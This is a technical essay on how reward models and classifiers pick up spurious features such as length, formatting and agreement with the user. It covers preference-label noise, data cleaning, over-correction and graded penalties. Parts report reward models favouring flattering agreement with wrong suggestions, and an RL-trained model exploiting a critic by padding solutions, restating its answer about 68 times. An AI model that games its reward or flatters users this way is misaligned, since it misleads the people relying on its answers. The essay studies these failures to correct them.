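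Even a perfect description of a feature does not help if the feature mixes two concepts. If one feature is active for both women and nursing, keeping it leaves the confounder in place and removing it deletes relevant information, so both choices are wrong. *SAEBench* tests for this by checking whether an autoencoder has separate features for gender and profession. The problem may have occurred to a small extent in the original experiment, where SHIFT alone left accuracy 4.5 points below that of a classifier trained on balanced data, and retraining closed the gap. The removed features may have carried some information about profession that retraining recovered from other features, or the classifier may only have needed to readjust its weights.

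Part of a confounder can also lie outside the dictionary. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the remainder ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal state. This remainder has no readable description, so an overseer who inspects only named features would miss any trace of gender in it.

Gender and profession are at least easy to tell apart in principle. The critics of the biographies test would rather see researchers separate flattery from correctness in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If a reward model had one feature for agreement with the user, it would be active both when an answer flatters a user who is wrong and when an answer rightly confirms what the user said. Removing that feature would make the reward model give both kinds of answer lower scores.

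## Errors in preference data and what a reward model learns from them

Whether a reward model rewards flattery, length or correctness depends largely on the human preferences that developers train it on. Developers usually collect these preferences by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. These people are overseers too, although nobody asks them about features.

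### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.10 gives 75%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) describes the usual way to build such a model. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This loss is large when the rejected answer scores much higher than the chosen one.

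A preference record shows which answer an annotator chose, but not why. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) lists five kinds of reason: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each has five subtypes, and those for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. The paper's method uses a language model to guess the reasons behind each choice. An ordinary reward model is trained without this information, so it gives weight to whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones across the dataset. If annotators often pick the longer answer, length can gain weight even if no annotator called it relevant.

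### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose a careful judge would prefer the first answer with probability P, and an annotator records the opposite choice with probability ε. Then

observed preference = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)

If each label is flipped at random with probability ε, the measured preference differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(P − ½), where P is the preference without errors. With ε = 0.25, every preference is half as far from 50% as it should be, but none changes direction. The main problem is that more data is needed, because measuring a preference that is half as strong takes about four times as many pairs when the two answers are close.

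This calculation assumes random errors. To see what structured errors do, suppose that in every pair one answer is clearly better and one is longer. In a simple reward model, the log-odds that people choose the better answer are w_q + w_l if it is the longer one and w_q − w_l if it is the shorter one, where w_q is the weight on quality and w_l is the weight on length.

If annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, w_q + w_l and w_q − w_l both equal log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so w_q is 1.10 and w_l is 0. If they are instead right 95% of the time when the better answer is longer and 55% when it is shorter, w_q + w_l = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and w_q − w_l = log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so w_q is 1.57 and w_l is 1.37. If the two cases are equally common, annotators are wrong 25% of the time in both datasets.

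| Right when the better answer is longer | Right when it is shorter | Errors overall | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 95% | 55% | 25% | 1.57 | 1.37 |
| 95% | 45% | 30% | 1.37 | 1.57 |

The model in the second row predicts that people will choose the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time. It still gives the better answer the higher score in every training pair, so a test on similar pairs would not reveal the problem. But a language model trained with these scores can write answers far longer than any in the data. If the score keeps rising in proportion to length, a length difference twice as large raises the score by 2.74, which is more than the difference in quality does. In the third row, the annotators are slightly worse at recognising good short answers, and the reward model already gives the longer, worse answer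 the higher score.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, express the flip model in terms of the training loss, with an error rate ρ(x) that can differ between examples. The expected loss on an example is (1 − ρ(x)) times the loss against the true label plus ρ(x) times the loss against the wrong label. In the second row of the table, ρ(x) averages 0.25, but it is 0.05 or 0.45 on any given example, depending on which answer is longer.

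*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in real preference data, and that training a language model on the resulting scores greatly amplifies even a slight skew. But annotators may not be the only cause of the bias towards length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score in a standard reward model, although the model's training data had no explicit preference for length.

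Length can also gain weight when annotators don't favour it, if the model is bad at recognising quality. Suppose the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and annotators make random errors 25% of the time. They will choose the longer answer in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of pairs. A model that can measure only length will give it a weight of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.

### Estimates of the noise

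Pan and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five widely used datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that contradict a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
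| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, records people's choices between two answers. "Chosen" means only that an answer was better than the other one, but Pan and colleagues model the label of one answer at a time. The figure of 39% is therefore not the share of choices that people got wrong.

If each pair consists of two randomly drawn answers, both will be above average or both below it in half the pairs. One will still have the label "chosen" and the other "rejected", so one of the two labels will not match how good that answer is by itself. A quarter of all labels would then look wrong even if annotators made no mistakes. The three datasets with low figures do not have this problem because they have ratings for individual answers, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. The large gap in the table may therefore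 reflect the type of label more than the annotators' care.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) gives a lower estimate for the same data, putting the known noise in HH-RLHF at 20% to 30%. It cites researchers who trained reward models on the pairs and looked for cases where the rejected answer scored higher. That method compares the two answers directly, but it also counts disagreements between people and a model as noise.

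Such methods can miss structured errors because the model learns them. Suppose a program flags a choice whenever the reward model gives the other answer a probability of at least 70%. With the random errors in the first row of the earlier table, the model gives the better answer a probability of 75%, so the program finds every error. With the structured errors in the second row, that probability is 95% when the better answer is longer but only 55% when it is shorter. The program then finds only the errors on pairs where the better answer is longer, which are 2.5% of all pairs and a tenth of the errors. If annotators chose the better answer only 30% of the time when it was shorter, the program would flag their correct choices on those pairs.

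Annotators can disagree without making errors. If 60% of careful readers prefer one answer, the 40% who choose the other are not mistaken. In the flip model, P = 0.6 with no errors gives the same observed preference as P = 1 with an error rate of 40%, so the choices alone don't show whether the comparison was close or the annotation was careless. Readers may also want different things, such as a brief answer or a full one, and Dawid and Skene's method would count that difference as error.

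### Cleaning preference data

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways to clean preference data. They applied each method to four datasets, trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset using direct preference optimization, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the original data. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the models' answers. GPT-4o, another language model, compared their answers to 200 test prompts per dataset.

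Some methods used other models' scores to find questionable choices. One had GPT-4o score both answers. Others used six public reward models and flagged a pair if most, or all, of them scored the rejected answer higher. Another trained reward models on the dataset itself and flagged the pairs with the smallest lead for the chosen answer. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or swapped their labels. Two other methods didn't use the labels and kept about 6,000 prompts for their complexity or diversity. The table shows the average score from the separate reward model for nine of the methods.

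| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most reward models disagree: swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
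| Smallest lead: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest lead: swap | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep the most diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Only one of the 13 methods raised the average score on all four datasets. It removed pairs when most of the reward models disagreed with the human choice. This method also raised the score in 30 of 32 comparisons across eight training algorithms, and in 11 of 16 across four other language models.

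Removing pairs gave a higher score than swapping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Swapping helps only if the other answer was better. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without the data needed to write them. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

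The improvement therefore does not show that the reward models were good at finding wrong choices. Selecting prompts without looking at the labels also raised the score on three of the four datasets, though only slightly on one. The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to explain by label errors. Removing the pairs on which all six reward models disagreed with the human choice cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair on which most of them disagreed, which includes those pairs, raised it to 8.48. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this.

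GPT-4o's comparisons make cleaning look more successful than the scores do. On UltraFeedback, all 13 cleaning methods produced a model that won or tied more than half the time, but only three raised the average score. Ties count in the cleaned model's favour, so a cleaned model that was only as good as its opponent would win or tie 65% of the time if the two tied on 30% of prompts.

Yeh and Li also tried removing between 10% and 40% of the pairs, and concluded that removing 20% to 30% works best. But the best share differed between datasets. For one method on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing 10% worked better than removing any larger share.

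They point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are correct, so the benchmark cannot measure how many errors each method finds or how many correct labels it removes. This matters most for structured errors. If all six reward models score long answers higher, they will tend to reject people's choices of short ones, and an evaluator with the same bias will approve of the result.

Pan and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them on purpose. Their method compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves the worst-fitting share of the data out of training. With 20% of labels flipped, it reduced mean squared error by 24% on HelpSteer and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF compared with ordinary training. It worked best when the share left out roughly matched the share of wrong labels. But they flipped labels at fixed rates, so the test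 did not include errors that depend on an answer's content. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow the same patterns as correct labels.

### Removing credit for needed detail

A developer might respond to a length bias by making the score independent of length. In the example with 95% and 55% accuracy, that would be right, because length gained its weight only from annotators' mistakes. But the same choices could come from readers who value detail that the developer's measure of quality leaves out. Declaring length spurious would then be a false flag, and the developer cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is true.

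The value of length also depends on the prompt. Suppose that, between two equally accurate answers, people prefer the longer one 80% of the time for three-quarters of prompts and the shorter one 80% of the time for the rest. A model that always favours the longer answer will match 65% of their choices. A model that cannot use length will match 50%, the same as guessing. A model that favours the longer answer for the first group of prompts and the shorter one for the rest can reach 80%.

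Bu and colleagues measured this kind of over-correction on the WebGPT dataset. They compared an ordinary reward model with two existing corrections: Bal, which balances the training data by length, and ODIN, which gives the model separate outputs for quality and length. Their method, ALBM, also has two outputs but adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt. The table shows how often each model disagreed with the human choice, for pairs where length mattered to the choice ("length-sensitive") and pairs where it did not ("length-neutral").

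| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures, length-neutral pairs | Failures, length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Bal | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both existing corrections removed the correlation with length, but they more than doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive pairs, bringing it close to that of guessing. ALBM's correlation was also close to zero, yet it failed much less often on those pairs. A low correlation over all prompts therefore does not show that a model weighs length correctly on each prompt.

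The researchers sorted the pairs into two groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by asking whether the question needed detail. In some of the length-sensitive pairs, annotators may have chosen a long answer for no good reason, and it is correct to disagree with them on those pairs.

The over-correction carried over to language models trained with these scores. Before this training, answers averaged 198 tokens (words or parts of words). Training with the ordinary reward model raised the average to 261, and training with Bal cut it to 125. GPT-4o preferred the Bal model's answers to the ordinary model's 25% of the time and the reverse 45% of the time, or 20% and 56% on length-sensitive prompts. With ALBM, answers averaged 228 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred them to the ordinary model's 37% of the time and the reverse 28% of the time. GPT-4o may favour longer answers,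 which would exaggerate Bal's loss.

### Newer models that penalise length

Some developers have already over-corrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. They compared an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words), and then with a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding should not make a model prefer the wrong answer. They also tried to repair the models by averaging each model's internal state over padded answers and over concise ones, taking the difference as the direction for length, and deleting that direction. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer the higher score.

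| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Concise after repair | Padded after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and scored 83.7% on padded answers only because they were longer. The four newer models were biased toward shorter answers, which lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's score by 25 points. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues find that such efforts can reverse that preference.

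The repair made the older model's scores depend less on length and restored some credit for length in the newer models. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, it lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Training can also exploit any dependence on length that remains after a correction, whether it favors longer or shorter answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with competition mathematics instead of human preferences. The scores came from a critic, a network that predicts whether a solution will turn out to be correct. The critic gave longer solutions lower scores, partly because they were more often wrong. But even when solutions to the same problem had the same outcome, the longer ones scored lower (a correlation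 of −0.43).

The researchers estimated the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect solutions so that the correction would not erase the difference between them. They then trained language models with different amounts of this correction. They measured the correction's strength by how much it varied among solutions to the same problem, relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect ones. Accuracy on the AIME 2026 test was 21.2% before this training.

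| Strength of the correction | Change in length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The language model shortened its solutions and lost accuracy when no correction was applied. With the strongest correction, it lengthened them, and accuracy rose to the highest level in the sweep before falling to the lowest. By the end of that run, the average solution stated its answer about 68 times. Converting the corrected score to pass or fail worked better. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 training steps, because changing the length of a passing solution could not raise its score.

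### Separating length and style from content

A safer correction would remove only the undeserved credit for length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, treat a preference for a longer answer as bias only if its content is no better than the shorter answer's. To apply this rule, they automatically rewrite answers at different lengths while trying to keep the meaning. If more than half of the rewrites reverse the reward model's choice, they count the pair as biased. They then shorten the winning answer to the length of the losing one and train the reward model to prefer the losing one.

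This works only if the shortened answer keeps everything that made the original better. If it drops a step that the reader needs, the reward model was right to change its choice, and the new training pair lowers the model's scores for useful detail. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to check that the shortened answer keeps the original meaning, so a classifier error can cause a false flag. They report less length bias and more concise answers.

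Formatting raises the same problem, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of formatted and plain answers and preferred the formatted one in 57% of their verdicts. Five language models judged the same pairs, and four of them preferred formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate, so correcting it might remove a real preference. But with only 60 human verdicts, the 57% could easily be due to chance.

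Developers may also find it hard to correct formatting and length separately. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted 74,508 preference pairs to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, and found that this did not really affect formatting separately from length. *WorldPM* (2025) found that length had more influence than formatting.

Some tests of these corrections cannot detect overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set of human votes in which people chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would get every pair right. The set can show that a model favors longer answers too much, but a developer also needs pairs in which people had good reason to choose the longer answer.

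Agreement with the user is even harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. The models favoured agreeing with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time when it was wrong and 60% to nearly 100% of the time when it was right. Deleting a single direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

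## Setting how strongly a correction binds

A developer who thinks a model relies too much on a feature can apply a moderate penalty, which reduces the feature's influence without banning it. The right strength for the penalty depends on how likely the developer is to be wrong, and on how much harm would come from wrongly suppressing the feature or from letting the model keep relying on it too much.

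### The best penalty in the toy model

In the toy model from the first section, a penalty of strength λ cuts the weight on a doubtful feature z from 0.5 to w = 0.5/(1 + λ). The correct weight is 0.5 if z is relevant and 0 if it is a confounder. Let p be the probability that a flag on z is false. Let c be the cost of error from a surviving confounder, relative to the same amount of error from a lost relevant feature. The expected cost is then

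p(0.5 − w)² + c(1 − p)w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 0.5p/(p + c(1 − p)). The penalty that produces this weight is

λ = c(1 − p)/p

The best penalty, λ, is the odds that the flag is right multiplied by the cost ratio, c. If the flag has a 0.2 probability of being wrong and c = 1, then λ is 4 and the model keeps a weight of 0.1 on the flagged feature. The expected extra error is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for banning the feature and 0.20 for ignoring the flag.

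The next table applies the rule to flags from the panel of overseers described earlier. The last row is for a feature that nobody flagged, which has a 5% chance of being a confounder.

| Evidence about z | Chance that z is a confounder | λ if c = 1 | Share of weight kept if c = 1 | λ if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 63% | 1.7 | 37% | 17 |
| Three independent flags | 96% | 27 | 4% | 274 |
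| Three flags from one shared judgement | 63% | 1.7 | 37% | 17 |
| No flag | 5% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.53 |

The small penalty in the last row guards against missed confounders. With c = 1, it lowers the expected error only from 0.0125 to 0.0119. If a surviving confounder does ten times as much harm, the penalty lowers the expected loss from 0.125 to 0.082.

When wrongly banning a feature is as harmful as wrongly allowing it, the best penalty has an expected error of 0.25p(1 − p), where p is the share of flags that are false, and a hard ban has an expected error of 0.25p. The graded penalty therefore reduces expected error by a fraction p relative to the ban. The reduction is 20% when one flag in five is false but only 1% when one in a hundred is, so careful tuning helps most when overseers are unreliable.

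Tuning also requires an estimate of p. If the developer uses a wrong value q instead, the expected error rises by 0.25(q − p)². A hard ban amounts to assuming q = 0, so a graded penalty beats it only if q is less than twice the true p. For example, a developer who thinks 40% of flags are false when only 5% are gets an expected error of 0.043, compared with 0.013 under a ban.

### Where the rule breaks down

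The right value of λ depends on the units of z and on whether the training loss is a sum or an average. The toy model gives z a variance of 1, but if z is a length and the developer switches from metres to centimetres, the weight shrinks by a factor of 100 and λ has to grow by a factor of 10,000 to have the same effect. If a developer adds 4w² once to a sum of squared errors over 10,000 examples, the effective λ is 0.0004, and it shrinks further as examples are added. A flag on a confounder should not weaken in this way, because more training data cannot show whether z will still predict the answer where the model will be used. A statistician may accept the weakening when the penalty represents a prior belief about a weight, which should give way as data accumulate.

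Correlated features change the formula itself. Suppose the model may also use a feature x, which has correlation r with z and no effect of its own, and suppose the correlation persists in use. The same derivation now gives

λ = (1 − r²) · c(1 − p)/p

With r = 0.9, p = 0.2 and c = 1, the best λ falls from 4 to 0.76. Even this penalty only lowers the expected error from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas without x the best penalty lowered it to 0.04. If z is a confounder, x carries most of the same signal, so penalizing z alone shifts the model toward x.

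In a neural network, λ = 4 has no fixed meaning, because the gradient with respect to z varies across inputs. The rule might still help a developer set penalties relative to one another. In the table above, the penalty for three independent flags is 16 times the penalty for a single flag.

The hardest problem is that p is usually unknown. Developers normally choose settings like λ by testing several values on held-out data. If those data come from the same source as the training data, λ = 0 always scores best, because the error on them is (0.5 − w)² whether or not z is relevant.

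### Soft preferences and held-out data

Held-out data are more useful when the main danger is a false flag. In *Learning Credible Models* (2017), Wang, Oh and colleagues predicted which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterial gut infection. Their records contained 4,739 yes-or-no features, of which experts had named 264 as known risk factors. The researchers wanted the model to prefer these, but only as far as the data supported them.

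Their penalty is U + √(U² + K²), where U is the sum of the absolute weights on the features that experts did not name and K² is the sum of the squared weights on the features they named. Suppose a named and an unnamed feature are identical and their weights must add up to 1. The penalty is 1 if the named feature carries all the weight and 2 if the unnamed one does, so training puts the weight on the named feature. An unnamed feature can still gain weight if it adds information that the named features lack.

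| Treatment of the experts' list | AUC, infection | AUC, death in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (lasso penalty) | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Preferred | 0.753 | 0.815 |
| Preferred, but with the names shuffled at random | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Enforced, with all other features banned | 0.598 | 0.754 |

Enforcing the list was the most harmful choice in both tasks, because it banned every relevant feature that the experts had left out. With the soft preference, even a random list reduced accuracy only slightly, but the correct list did not improve it. The correct list mainly changed which of several correlated features the infection model used, which made the model easier for doctors to accept. Wang and colleagues tested the infection model on a later year at the same hospital, where many confounders would still have been predictive, so their results show the harm from false flags better than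 the benefit of correct ones.

*Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes Statsformer, a system that uses data to set how strongly a language model's relevance scores affect predictions. The language model gives each feature a score v, and one way of using the score is to multiply the feature's penalty by v^(−α). With α = 0, the scores have no effect. With α = 1, a feature with a score of 0.1 gets nine times the penalty of one with a score of 0.9, and with α = 2 it gets 81 times the penalty. Statsformer trains several kinds of model at each strength, tests them on data left out of their training, and combines them, giving more weight to those that predict best.

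Bad scores should do little harm because the mixture always includes models that ignore the scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mixture does about as well as the best possible combination of its members, apart from statistical error. When they inverted the scores, so that the least relevant features looked the most relevant, the system performed about as well as it did without scores. The original scores reduced prediction error by 26% on a leukaemia dataset with 189 patients and 1,000 features, but by less than 5% on each of the other seven datasets.

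The guarantee covers only new data from the same source as the training data. In the X-ray case, the metal token would improve predictions on held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. So if a language model correctly gave the token a low score, Statsformer would discount that score.

### Replacing yes or no with an estimated effect

A different way to avoid all-or-nothing flags is to estimate how much each feature should matter. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, do this for attributes such as the race of a tweet's author. The causal effect of an attribute is the change in the probability of a positive label when somebody switches the attribute on and leaves everything else to follow:

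T = P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(a = 0))

The word "do" means that the attribute is set from outside rather than merely observed. A confounder in their sense has T = 0. The method first estimates T for every attribute and then trains the model to minimise

L = prediction loss + R · Σᵢ average of [f(x) − f(xᵢ′) − Tᵢ]²

Here f is the model's output, xᵢ′ is the same example with attribute i switched, and R is the strength of the correction. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite each tweet to change its racial cues. An ordinary flag corresponds to T = 0, but T can also be small, large or negative, so unlike a mask, T can express a partial or reversed effect.

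However, an overseer does not always want a model to match a causal effect. In the pneumonia data, the full causal effect of asthma on death includes the effect of the intensive care that asthmatics received, and may well be protective. A model trained to match it would then keep the dangerous rule.

Effects are also hard to estimate when the attribute and the label are strongly linked, which is when a correction matters most. The table shows estimated effects for attributes whose true effect is zero, or presumably zero in the case of race in tweets. Each column heading gives the share of examples in which the attribute matches the variable it is linked to, so 0.5 means no link.

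| Data | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Artificial sentences, common cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, race | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues argue that the method works despite such errors because only the ranking of the effects has to be right. Their proof uses a simpler, linear version, which penalises the size of each attribute's weight in proportion to 1/|T|. Suppose the estimates are 0.29 for a causal attribute and 0.20 for a spurious one. The proof fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, so the penalty is 3.4 for a classifier that uses only the causal attribute, 5 for one that uses only the spurious attribute, and about 6 for one that uses both equally. If R is large enough, training selects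 the causal classifier, although the estimate for the spurious attribute is far from zero.

This result holds for one causal and one spurious attribute. With more attributes, the ranking must hold by a certain margin, and the proof shows only that the desired classifier beats the standard one, not that it beats every other classifier. The proof also assumes that the model already represents each attribute separately.

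The experiments compared the method with ordinary training and several other corrections. On the artificial sentences with a hidden common cause, the method had the highest average accuracy over cases that follow the usual pattern and cases that break it, and its predictions changed least when the spurious attribute changed. On the digits, most methods were about equally accurate, but this one again depended least on the spurious attribute. On the tweets, an earlier method by Mouli and Ribeiro was more accurate, but its predictions depended on race more than those of an uncorrected model.

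Mouli and Ribeiro's method labels each attribute as spurious or not, and on the artificial sentences it wrongly labeled the causal attribute as spurious. The graded method estimated that attribute's effect at about 0.29 to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.29.

The theorem does not explain the success on those sentences, though. When the link was 0.8 or stronger, both estimators the researchers tried wrongly ranked the spurious attribute's effect above the causal one's. Even when the researchers deliberately set the spurious attribute's effect to 1, the model's dependence on that attribute could stay near zero.

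A possible reason is that the loss, as printed, has the same target change T whether the attribute switches from on to off or from off to on. If d is the difference that the attribute makes to the output, the target is d = T for one kind of example and −d = T for the other. With equal numbers of both, the best compromise is d = 0, whatever the estimate. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the method was partly an ordinary ban and would have suppressed relevant attributes in the same way.

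### Discounting opinions copied from the data

The strength of a correction should depend only on the information the overseer adds beyond the data. If people see the model's results before they judge its features, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, their judgements can repeat noise in the data. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that tries to remove this effect.

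Suppose the system calculates from the training data that a word has an 80% chance of being relevant, and shows this figure to a user, who answers 90%. This raises the odds from 4 to 9. If the user combined the displayed figure with their own knowledge by the rules of probability, that knowledge contributed a factor of 9/4, or 2.25. A system that treats the answer as fresh evidence multiplies 4 by 9, which counts the training data twice and gives odds of 36, a probability of 97%. The corrected system multiplies 4 by 2.25 and gets the user's 90%. A penalty based on the double-counted odds would be too strong by the same factor of four.

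The analysis covers 45 of the 48 students and researchers recruited for the study. The task was to predict star ratings of kitchen products from 500 reviews, and participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words or phrases was relevant. The sliders started at the system's own estimates for 22 participants and at zero for the other 23, who saw no estimates.

| Feedback | Mean squared error on new reviews |
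|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who saw estimates, taken at face value | 1.744 |
| The same, with copied opinion discounted | 1.705 |

Discounting helped for all 22 participants. It also reduced the correlation between their feedback and the system's estimates from 0.46 to −0.017, which Daee and colleagues take as a sign of success. But feedback from the people who saw no estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because people and data often point to the same words for good reasons. A correction that removed only copying should therefore have left a correlation of about 0.33.

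The method can exaggerate people's disagreement with the system, as it did for the word "disappointed." The system put the word's relevance at 99%, and people who saw this estimate answered 96% on average. From that small drop, the method infers that their own knowledge put the probability at about 20%, yet people who had not seen the estimate gave 85%. The error does little damage here, because the system combines the 20% with its own 99% and returns to 96%. It would matter if a developer used the inferred 20% to set a penalty elsewhere.

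### Learning from a teacher who sometimes errs

A learner that gets feedback over many rounds can also wait for confirmation before it acts on a correction, or act at once and undo the change later. Theorists have compared these policies in discriminative feature feedback, a protocol in which the teacher explains each mistake by naming one feature. Each round has four steps:

1. A new example arrives, such as a dolphin.
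2. The learner predicts a label and cites an earlier example as its reason: this is a fish, like the halibut.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that separates the two examples. The halibut has gills and the dolphin does not.

In an example from Sabato (2022), *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, the learner adds "has gills" to its rule for animals like the halibut. The theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. Sabato notes that a learner with a perfect teacher makes at most about m² mistakes, however many features exist.

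An exception is a round in which the teacher's label or feature does not fit the groups. If the teacher said "has scales" instead of "has gills", the feature would still distinguish the halibut from the dolphin, but the learner's rule would exclude catfish, which have no scales. Even a careful teacher can produce an exception, and Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, mention the platypus, which does not fit simple rules.

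A learner could try to treat exceptions as correct and add more groups to fit them. Dasgupta and Sabato show that this can fail badly, since a single exception can increase the number of groups needed from one to more than the number of available features. Their own algorithm waits. It adds a feature to a rule only after the teacher has named that feature against the rule more than s times, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could agree on it. It deletes rules that attract too many inconsistent corrections. With at most k exceptions, the number of mistakes is at most

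(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

This limit depends on both the number and the pattern of errors, because repeated errors raise s and make the learner wait longer.

Sabato later found that waiting is unnecessary. The newer algorithm adds each feature immediately and deletes any rule that reaches m features, because a correct rule never needs more than m − 1. It makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes and does not require s or k as inputs. If every group has its own label, another version can remove single features from a rule instead of deleting the whole rule, and it makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes in expectation. The table gives the limits for ten groups.

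| Exceptions | Wait, at most 1 alike | Wait, at most 10 alike | Act at once, delete bad rules | Act at once, repair rules (one group per label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 2,220 | 190 | 240 |
| 100 | 13,200 | 22,110 | 1,090 | 780 |

These guarantees cover the worst possible order of examples, so a learner would normally do better, and the ranking of typical results could differ. Still, they suggest that a strong correction is less dangerous if the learner can recognise and reverse a bad one. This learner can do so because later examples reveal the mistake. If a feature is banned before a model's release, there is no such evidence unless somebody keeps checking the model's answers.

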